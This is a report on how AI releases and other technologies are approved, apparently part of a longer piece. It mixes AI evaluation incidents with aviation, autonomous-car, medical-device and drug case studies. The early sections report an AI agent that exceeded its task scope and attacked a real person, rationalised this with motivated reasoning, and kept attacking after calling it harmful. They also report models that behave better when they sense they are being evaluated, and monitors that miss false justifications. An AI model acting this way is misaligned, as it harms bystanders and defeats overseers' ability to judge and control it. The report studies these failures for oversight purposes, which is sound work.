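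AISI made mistakes of its own. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the intended scope. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The agent's unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then stopped all the runs within an hour.

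Testing an autonomous system safely is a separate skill, and it isn't clear that developers have more of it than outside reviewers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into outside systems during tests that a partner had built. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

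### What AISI could and could not explain

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. During the test the model had called its targets "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), using a method that needed no access to the model's training.

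On long tasks, an AI agent periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be harmful and whether it was within the scope of the task.

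It took about four additions on average before most of Mythos 5's responses described the attack as harmful and out of scope. But when the model continued the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with 16 additions. When the investigators also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples (12 per cent), though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 31 per cent.

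A mistaken belief that the target was simulated therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning", in which the model uses bad reasons to conclude that its plan is acceptable. For instance, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file.

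The investigators could not establish why the model answered questions so much better than it behaved. Anthropic's training in good conduct may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues write that checking this would require detailed information about the training process. Skilled outsiders measured the fault and ruled out a simple explanation, but finding the cause, and probably fixing it, required knowledge that Anthropic held.

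More documents would not necessarily have given AISI all of that knowledge. Buhl and colleagues point out that some of what developers know is tacit, and hard to convey even when the law requires them to share information. An engineer may remember that a similar change went badly two models ago but never have written it down. An outsider can pick up some of this by working alongside the developer's staff, but it takes time. Some regulators, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, instead let the maker's own staff do part of the approval work.

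### When outsiders know more than the developer

AISI could also compare models from different companies. In the October investigation, six of the seven models, four from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of this mismatch in just three models, all from Anthropic.

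AISI had the full written reasoning of all these models and could switch off their filters against hacking. A developer doesn't normally have this access to a competitor's models. Anthropic could have studied Mythos 5 for months without learning that OpenAI's models had a similar fault, which matters because a fault found in both companies' models is less likely to come from one company's training mistake.

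Outside specialists can also know more about a particular danger. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's model could help with biological weapons and other misuse of biology. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October. SecureBio delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

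OpenAI relies on its models to refuse dangerous requests and on separate filters to catch those the models don't refuse. SecureBio tested an early variant of one model with the filters off, asking it for help evading biosecurity screening, and it rarely refused. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had not behaved this way in a comparable test. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task.

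Versions with all their production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would probably not have reached the public. But OpenAI would have released the model with one layer of safeguards much weaker than before. The outsiders contributed their knowledge of which requests to try, while OpenAI knew how to change the model.

AISI has built computer security tests that require considerable knowledge of how organisations defend their networks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Designers of such tests usually plant a weakness for the model to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy and put the network through a security review. Both Astra models still solved it. Governments may also hold classified knowledge of what hostile states are trying to do, which a developer can't get by hiring more engineers.

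Outside review can help a developer find problems it missed in its own records. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached the internet during hacking tests, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. An outsider would have needed Anthropic's records and computers to search on that scale, but Anthropic had held the evidence of the fourth incident for months without noticing it.

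### The missing method

Skilled reviewers who know a system well still need a way to decide whether it is safe enough. Engineers reviewing a car's brakes have decades of agreed tests and known failure rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no stable scientific consensus for frontier AI because the technology changes so fast. Most standards for managing AI risks predate general-purpose models and deal with narrower systems.

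Some of the problems they list can be solved without new science. For example, they write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An outside reviewer with ordinary skill could already check for such a list and require the developer to write one if it is missing.

The harder problem is what a safety case for a very capable model should argue. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer can argue that the model is unable to cause serious harm, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that other trustworthy AI systems have verified that it won't. In 2024 only the argument from inability had reasonably well-established methods, and Buhl and colleagues expected that argument to fail as models improved.

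Developers can largely no longer argue that their models are unable to hack. A developer whose model breaks into a network with no planted weakness has to rely instead on controls or on the model's good behaviour. Mythos 5 shows how difficult it is to judge behaviour, because a reviewer who only questioned the model about the attack would have formed a much better impression of it than one who watched it work.

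Watching the model work is becoming less reliable too. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay experiments because it recognised too often that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 attacked in none of the replays, but it also showed more awareness that it might be under evaluation, which the investigators think may partly explain the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being evaluated.

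Anthropic knows how it trained these models, and a few researchers at both organisations could read the full transcripts, but they still disagreed about a question that matters a great deal for a release. An internal safety board would have no better method for answering it.

### Can AI models supply the expertise?

If skilled reviewers are scarce, AI models might do some of their work. They already help read transcripts. AISI combined automated scanning with expert analysis to review its 122 runs. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. No outside body could employ enough people to review that many by hand.

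Judgement is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell better AI safety research proposals from worse ones. Approving a release is a different task, but both require judging whether a technique would work and how much its results would prove, without an answer key.

The team needed human judgements to compare the models with, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score each from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered each group of proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept only judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

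The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77 per cent. Guessing would average 50 per cent, and with so few pairs luck could easily move a score by five points in either direction, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence that it did better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models at general agentic work, scored near chance.

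Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 per cent of the time on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. They also found some evidence that, when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it.

The test may underrate both the researchers and Fable 5. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 produced little text and could not search the web. A real review would allow weeks. The human benchmark also measures agreement, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could sometimes have been right.

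Before any discussion, estimated agreement among the researchers was only 53 per cent. Discussion and the restriction to confident judgements raised it to 68 per cent, and dropping the close calls raised it to 77. Some of the early disagreement came from misread proposals, which discussion can fix, and some came from different views on whether a technique would work. If experienced researchers disagree this much about proposals, two competent review teams could easily reach different verdicts on the same safety case, and a model trained on their judgements would have no agreed standard to learn.

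AI monitors can also miss bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's false reasoning would have made its actions look justified. An outside team that uses AI to read millions of transcripts therefore still needs people who can recognise false justifications. If the team uses the developer's own model, it also has to consider whether that model shares the fault the team is looking for.

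## What happened when outside approval failed in other industries?

Outside reviewers have approved aircraft, medical implants, factories and drugs for decades, and official investigators have closely examined some of the worst failures. An approval can fail because the reviewer lacks information, lacks expertise, or has an incentive not to look hard. Most failures have more than one of these causes. Missing information was the main cause in the Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise cases, while bad incentives best explain the failures with PIP breast implants and pollution audits in Gujarat. The American review of thalidomide succeeded with surprisingly little information.

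### What MCAS did and how it grew

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted without any command from the pilots, most of whom did not know it existed.

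The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, and the pilots lost control. The same fault had occurred on that aircraft the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the pilots again lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

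MCAS was much weaker at first, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It could act only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing let it act at lower speeds too, because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall. Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An earlier version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

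Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examines the consequences. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily handle, and the full 2.5 degrees in ten. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

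### What the FAA was and was not told

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had reasons to play it down. A new function could mean more scrutiny, and Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. According to their minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The House Committee accepts that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing presented MCAS as new in some documents.

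Only some FAA staff learned of the 2016 redesign, which made MCAS more powerful. Boeing says it told the agency about the change many times, and FAA test pilots flew the new version. But the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know about the extra power when he recommended letting Boeing oversee the system, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual did not know either. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed that official the request about three hours after two Boeing executives had approved the redesign. House investigators could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign when he sent the email.

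Boeing also kept its most worrying analyses internal, and FAA rules did not require it to submit them. One found that a sensor failure could be catastrophic but judged it extremely unlikely. Another, revised after the redesign, found that a false activation would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Several FAA engineers told the inspector general that they first saw a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

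The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that information about MCAS was so fragmented, and went to such disconnected groups, that the FAA could hardly have recognised what the system might do. The panel thought that the FAA's technical staff would probably have required a special analysis if they had known the details, and that this analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots normally use to raise and lower the nose.

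Even with better information, the FAA might still have accepted the four-second assumption, because it had very few specialists in how pilots behave. The assumption came from the agency's own guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The panel found no studies to support it, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times.

Checking Boeing's statistics also required expertise. For one MCAS failure classed as "hazardous", Boeing had to show a probability of no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the chance of the system failing by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was for choosing flight tests and should not have been used in this calculation.

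The FAA's conduct after the first crash is further evidence that a lack of information was not the only problem. The agency warned pilots about the fault in November 2018. In December it estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. By February 2019 it had studied MCAS in detail, and a draft review had found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no breach of the rules. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying until 13 March, three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already grounded it.

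### Delegated certification

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its delegated unit. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

The FAA divided the MAX's certification into separate plans. It had delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing in late 2013, 79 of 91 by November 2016, and all of them by March 2017. At first it kept the approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the final approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

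Delegation is supposed to give a regulator the insiders' knowledge, but Boeing's delegated staff knew things the FAA did not. Four of them knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction, and the House Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 one raised concerns inside Boeing, but not with the FAA, about repeated activations and faulty sensor readings, the two problems that later brought down both aircraft. Boeing's procedures required staff to try to settle such questions internally first, and in a company survey that year 39 per cent of respondents reported "undue pressure".

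The investigators disagree about how far delegation is to blame. The House report, which the Democratic majority's staff wrote, blames excessive delegation and "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the industry it regulated. It describes FAA managers overruling their own experts at Boeing's request, including over lightning protection on the 787. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. It wanted the FAA to be better staffed, and also to encourage manufacturers to set up a safety function independent of the design organisation, with the authority to influence the design.

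All of this happened even though Boeing and the FAA followed the certification procedure, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. An approval that shows only that a product meets the rules is a poor guide to its safety when the rules were written without that kind of product in mind.

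### What the FAA has changed since

The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the MAX, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020 (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation). It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the kind of analysis that Boeing kept internal in 2016. It also restricts the FAA from delegating critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

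The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office still lists two as open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule, which lets a new version of an old aircraft avoid some newer requirements. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a 1967 design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rule handled separate changes well but their combined effects badly.

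The FAA has also returned some work to Boeing. It took over the final check of each new MAX after the crashes, and of each new 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA did these checks in alternate weeks, which the FAA (2025) argued would let its inspectors spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. Boeing and the FAA reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the agency gave all the checks back to Boeing, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

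The alternating weeks allowed a rare direct comparison between a company's staff and government inspectors, but they were an easy test for Boeing. Its staff knew the FAA was comparing results, and they may be less strict now that the comparison has ended. Airways' *FAA Restores Boeing Authority* (2026) also points out that the checks concern individual aircraft, not the design. Similar findings on whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design are therefore little evidence of how Boeing's staff would judge another system like MCAS.

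### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, which General Motors owned, needed a DMV permit to run driverless cars in California and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge passengers. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless services throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from the city and its fire department. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

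On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise played ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

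General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, which Cruise published in January 2024, gives a somewhat different account. Cruise staff had meant to show regulators the whole video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV, and those who attended did not point it out. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. That finding deserves some caution because the company under investigation paid for the work. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation.

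Giving the regulators more documents would probably not have made the 2023 permits safer. Nobody seems to have foreseen that another vehicle could throw a pedestrian under the car, and a tester was unlikely to choose that scenario. The regulators lacked the information they needed after the crash, when they had to decide whether the cars could stay on the road. For several days the DMV let the cars keep operating without knowing that one of them had dragged the pedestrian. If a rule had required the car's complete recording to go straight to the regulator after any serious crash, the DMV would not have had to rely on Cruise's account.

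### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone gel breast implants. To sell them in the EU, it needed a certificate from a notified body, a private company that a government authorises to check medical devices. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body. PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland (separate from TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo), which certified PIP's quality system from 1997.

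A review of a quality system mainly examines a company's procedures and records for buying materials, controlling production and handling complaints. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not examine PIP's business records or have any implants tested.

For years the French breast implant maker PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that his staff hid the evidence before inspections. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had the implants. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years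 in prison.

An auditor with ordinary skills could have uncovered the fraud by comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant sales. To use invented figures, if PIP sold 100,000 implants a year and each held 300 grams of gel, it would have needed 30 tonnes of approved gel. An auditor who found invoices for only 10 tonnes would have known that the implants contained something else. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed PIP.

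The EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. It left compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. In France, however, the Court of Cassation overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that the company had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

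TÜV Rheinland lacked the crucial information, but the law already allowed it to visit the manufacturer unannounced. It had little reason to do so, because the manufacturer paid its fee and could choose a different notified body next time, and the law did not require unannounced visits. No court established that the fee made TÜV Rheinland less thorough, so blaming incentives is an inference from how the system worked. Since 2017, EU law has required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

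### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

A case like PIP cannot show what the auditor would have done under a different arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this with an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each factory chose and paid.

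The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers back-checked the auditors by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

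The old system produced almost worthless reports. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Even if every factory the auditors named was in breach, so were 52 of the 93 in each hundred that they passed. A clean audit therefore lowered the chance that a factory was in breach from 59 per cent to 56 per cent at best.

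Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. If this reduction applied equally to particulates, and pollution had stayed the same, a clean audit would have lowered the estimated chance that a factory was in breach from 59 per cent to about 20. Factories in fact cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

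Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on the factories in the new one, so a difference in skill or equipment cannot explain the result. This is the best evidence in these cases that incentives alone can make outside approval unreliable and that changing them can fix it. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or accuracy bonuses. It also concerned a quantity that a second engineer could remeasure. An AI developer's safety case has no such measurement to check, which limits how far the result applies to proposals for assigning AI auditors at random.

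### Why the FDA could refuse thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected.

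Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found the evidence thin. Much of it was favourable reports from doctors, with too little on how the body absorbed the drug or on its long-term effects. Kelsey told the company that its application was incomplete. Each time the company sent more material, the 60 days started again and she found further gaps.

In February 1961 Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for thalidomide, read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug for months. She asked Richardson-Merrell to explain, and then to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. During the Second World War she had studied how rabbits process quinine, and had found that fetuses could not break it down as adults did. The company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times to press for approval.

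In November 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The following March, Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects because of thalidomide, including 17 the FDA counted in the United States. The company had already given the drug to some 20,000 patients there through doctors who were supposedly testing it, which the law allowed without the FDA's approval.

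Kelsey held thalidomide back without knowing that it caused birth defects. The law put the burden of proof on the company, which had to submit adequate tests of the drug's safety, so she could object because evidence was missing. She had no access to the company's laboratories and ran no trials of her own, but she needed enough skill to recognise weak evidence and superiors who would support her. Her salary also did not depend on the company.

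The effect of missing information depends on who has the burden of proof. Boeing's omissions made MCAS look harmless to the FAA, but Richardson-Merrell's omissions kept thalidomide off the market because the company had to show the FDA that the drug was safe. This requirement gives companies a reason to produce evidence, including evidence that nobody outside the company knows to ask for.

Kelsey's success also depended on other countries having failed to stop thalidomide. Her objections mainly delayed the drug until harm to children in those countries proved it was dangerous. The same demands would have delayed a safe and useful drug just as long. When a new AI model goes on sale everywhere on the same day, a cautious regulator has no earlier users to learn from. Thalidomide is famous because the reviewer turned out to be right, so the case doesn't show how often FDA reviewers of that period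 approved drugs they should have stopped.

### Which failures could better access, skill or pay have prevented?

| Case | Main cause | Better access | More skill | Different pay or incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Missing information | Probably, if the FAA's safety engineers had seen the redesign and the hazard analyses | Would have helped, especially on pilots' reactions | Would have helped delegated staff to report concerns |
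| Cruise | Missing information | Would have prevented the misleading account, but probably not the crash | Unlikely to have helped | Heavier penalties for omissions might have helped |
| PIP implants | Bad incentives | Little help alone, since the certifier did not use the access it had | Not needed | Probably, together with a duty to make surprise checks |
| Gujarat audits | Bad incentives | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, as the experiment demonstrated |

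Only the Gujarat entry is based on an experiment. The others are judgements made in hindsight, which makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. The panel that reviewed the MAX believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but the FAA's response to the Lion Air crash is a reason to be less confident in that.

Missing expertise contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, but it was not the main cause of any of these failures. This may be partly because investigators can more easily find a withheld document or a hidden drum of silicone than a question that no reviewer knew to ask. For frontier AI, where nobody has a settled method for judging safety, missing expertise could easily matter more than it did in these cases.

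The cases also weaken the argument that insiders make better gatekeepers because they know more. Boeing employees knew about the ten-second reaction, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and PIP's staff knew what was in the implants, all before any regulator did. None of the three companies used that knowledge to stop its product in time.

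## What can an internal independent safety function do, and how does it fail?

An internal independent safety function should prevent failures like those at Boeing, Cruise and PIP by giving the power to hold back a release to people who can see a danger early. The US Navy has run one for its submarines for six decades, with a very good record. At NASA, engineers worried about damage to the space shuttle Columbia, but the safety staff did not take up their concerns.

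### What insiders can do before a release

An insider can question a design while it is still easy to change. Suppose Waymo's engineers are deciding how the closed-lane remedy should recognise a closure. They could rely on a feed of planned roadworks, on what the cameras see, or on both. A safety reviewer can ask what happens when the feed is an hour out of date, and dealing with the answer may take a few days. An outside assessor usually sees the same choice months later, when changing it would delay the launch. Boeing made this kind of choice when it let MCAS rely on one sensor.

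An insider can also order new tests as questions come up. A reviewer who notices that all the simulated closures use orange cones can ask for barrels, flares and parked police cars, and have the results within days. An outsider has to negotiate for access and work on the developer's schedule. SecureBio, for example, had less than three weeks between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

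A permanent internal safety unit sees every version of a system, including those that never leave the company. Because it has followed each change, it is more likely to be justifiably confident that a new version is no worse than the last. That confidence greatly reduces the testing the new version needs.

Finally, a company can delay its own release without a legal process, whereas a regulator has to find grounds in its rules, which the company may contest. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped training an advanced model and slowed its releases because of security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the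 company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

No authority had to prove anything in these cases. But they are better evidence that developers can stop quickly than that independent reviewers can make them stop. Amodei described Anthropic's delay as proactive, and the chief executive may have made the decision without involving a safety unit. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not initially punish the company for the delay. They might react less favourably to a delay that let a competitor take the company's customers.

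### Waymo's release procedure

Waymo has published one of the more detailed accounts of how a developer decides to release an autonomous system. Favarò and colleagues describe the twelve criteria Waymo's reviewers use to judge each candidate version.

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether the fixes work |
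| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with how an attentive human driver would cope |
| Predicted collisions | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
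| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving, especially near fast roads |
| Rules of the road | How often the car obeys the traffic rules that apply where it drives |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often new situations of this kind still turn up |
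| Conservative severity estimates | Every reported bug, judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Remaining risks rated above "very low", each with a deadline for resolving it |
| Field safety | New problems in service, which can lead Waymo to suspend part or all of it |

Several of these criteria apply to the closed-lane remedy. Entering a closed lane breaks a traffic rule, and a car that stops in front of the cones on a freeway creates a different danger, which the reviewers would count as impeded progress. The three incidents near Burlingame would also count as bugs. Some criteria measure how thoroughly staff did their work rather than how the car drives, such as whether they finished every safety analysis in scope.

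Before there are any results, the methodology owners, each responsible for one evaluation method, propose targets. The steering committee turns these into guidance for the planned release, and the Safety Board approves or changes it. Fixing the targets first makes it harder to lower them for a version that narrowly misses. When the owners present their reports on the finished version, senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, which gives the leaders some protection against a summary that omits unfavorable findings.

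No criterion automatically blocks a release. The board weighs all twelve together, along with other information such as whether operations staff are ready. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked an entire deployment and led to restrictions on an active one, but they do not describe either case. This discretion lets the board ignore a failed measure that has an innocent explanation, but it would also let a board under pressure explain away a failure that mattered.

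The separate team that writes the safety case is more likely to notice an assumption that the methodology owners stopped questioning years ago. The owners check that the team has described the methods correctly, and another internal reviewer then looks for bias. But the team's doubts about a method affect a particular version only if the committee or the board acts on them.

The board also approves where, how widely and how fast to release a new version. Suppose a version has a fault that causes one crash per million miles, and the fleet drives 600,000 miles a day (both figures are invented). If Waymo releases the version to the whole fleet at once, it can expect about four crashes in the first week. If only 5 per cent of the cars get it, the expected number falls to 0.2. A slow start therefore limits the harm, but it is a poor way to discover such a fault, because the chance of even one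 crash that week is only 19 per cent.

The paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. Readers learn what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be. All nine authors work for Waymo, and the paper doesn't report how often the board has said no. The June and November recalls over freeway closures show that the procedure doesn't catch everything. The board presumably approved the versions involved, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers missed the fault or judged the risk acceptable.

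### SUBSAFE

The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew could not then empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. It does not cover fires, weapons or navigation.

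A new submarine doesn't go to sea without a certificate. The programme divides authority between three groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides whether any departure from them is acceptable. A safety and quality office checks that the work meets the requirements. A manager who is running late can choose only among options that the technical authority has accepted.

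Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning a measurement, test record or observation that someone else can verify. If the record for a critical weld is missing, the weld does not count as sound, however good the welder was. The people who want to sail therefore bear the burden of proof, much as thalidomide's maker did under the FDA's rules.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 20 more. The difference is far too large to be luck, though better designs and training must have contributed along with SUBSAFE.

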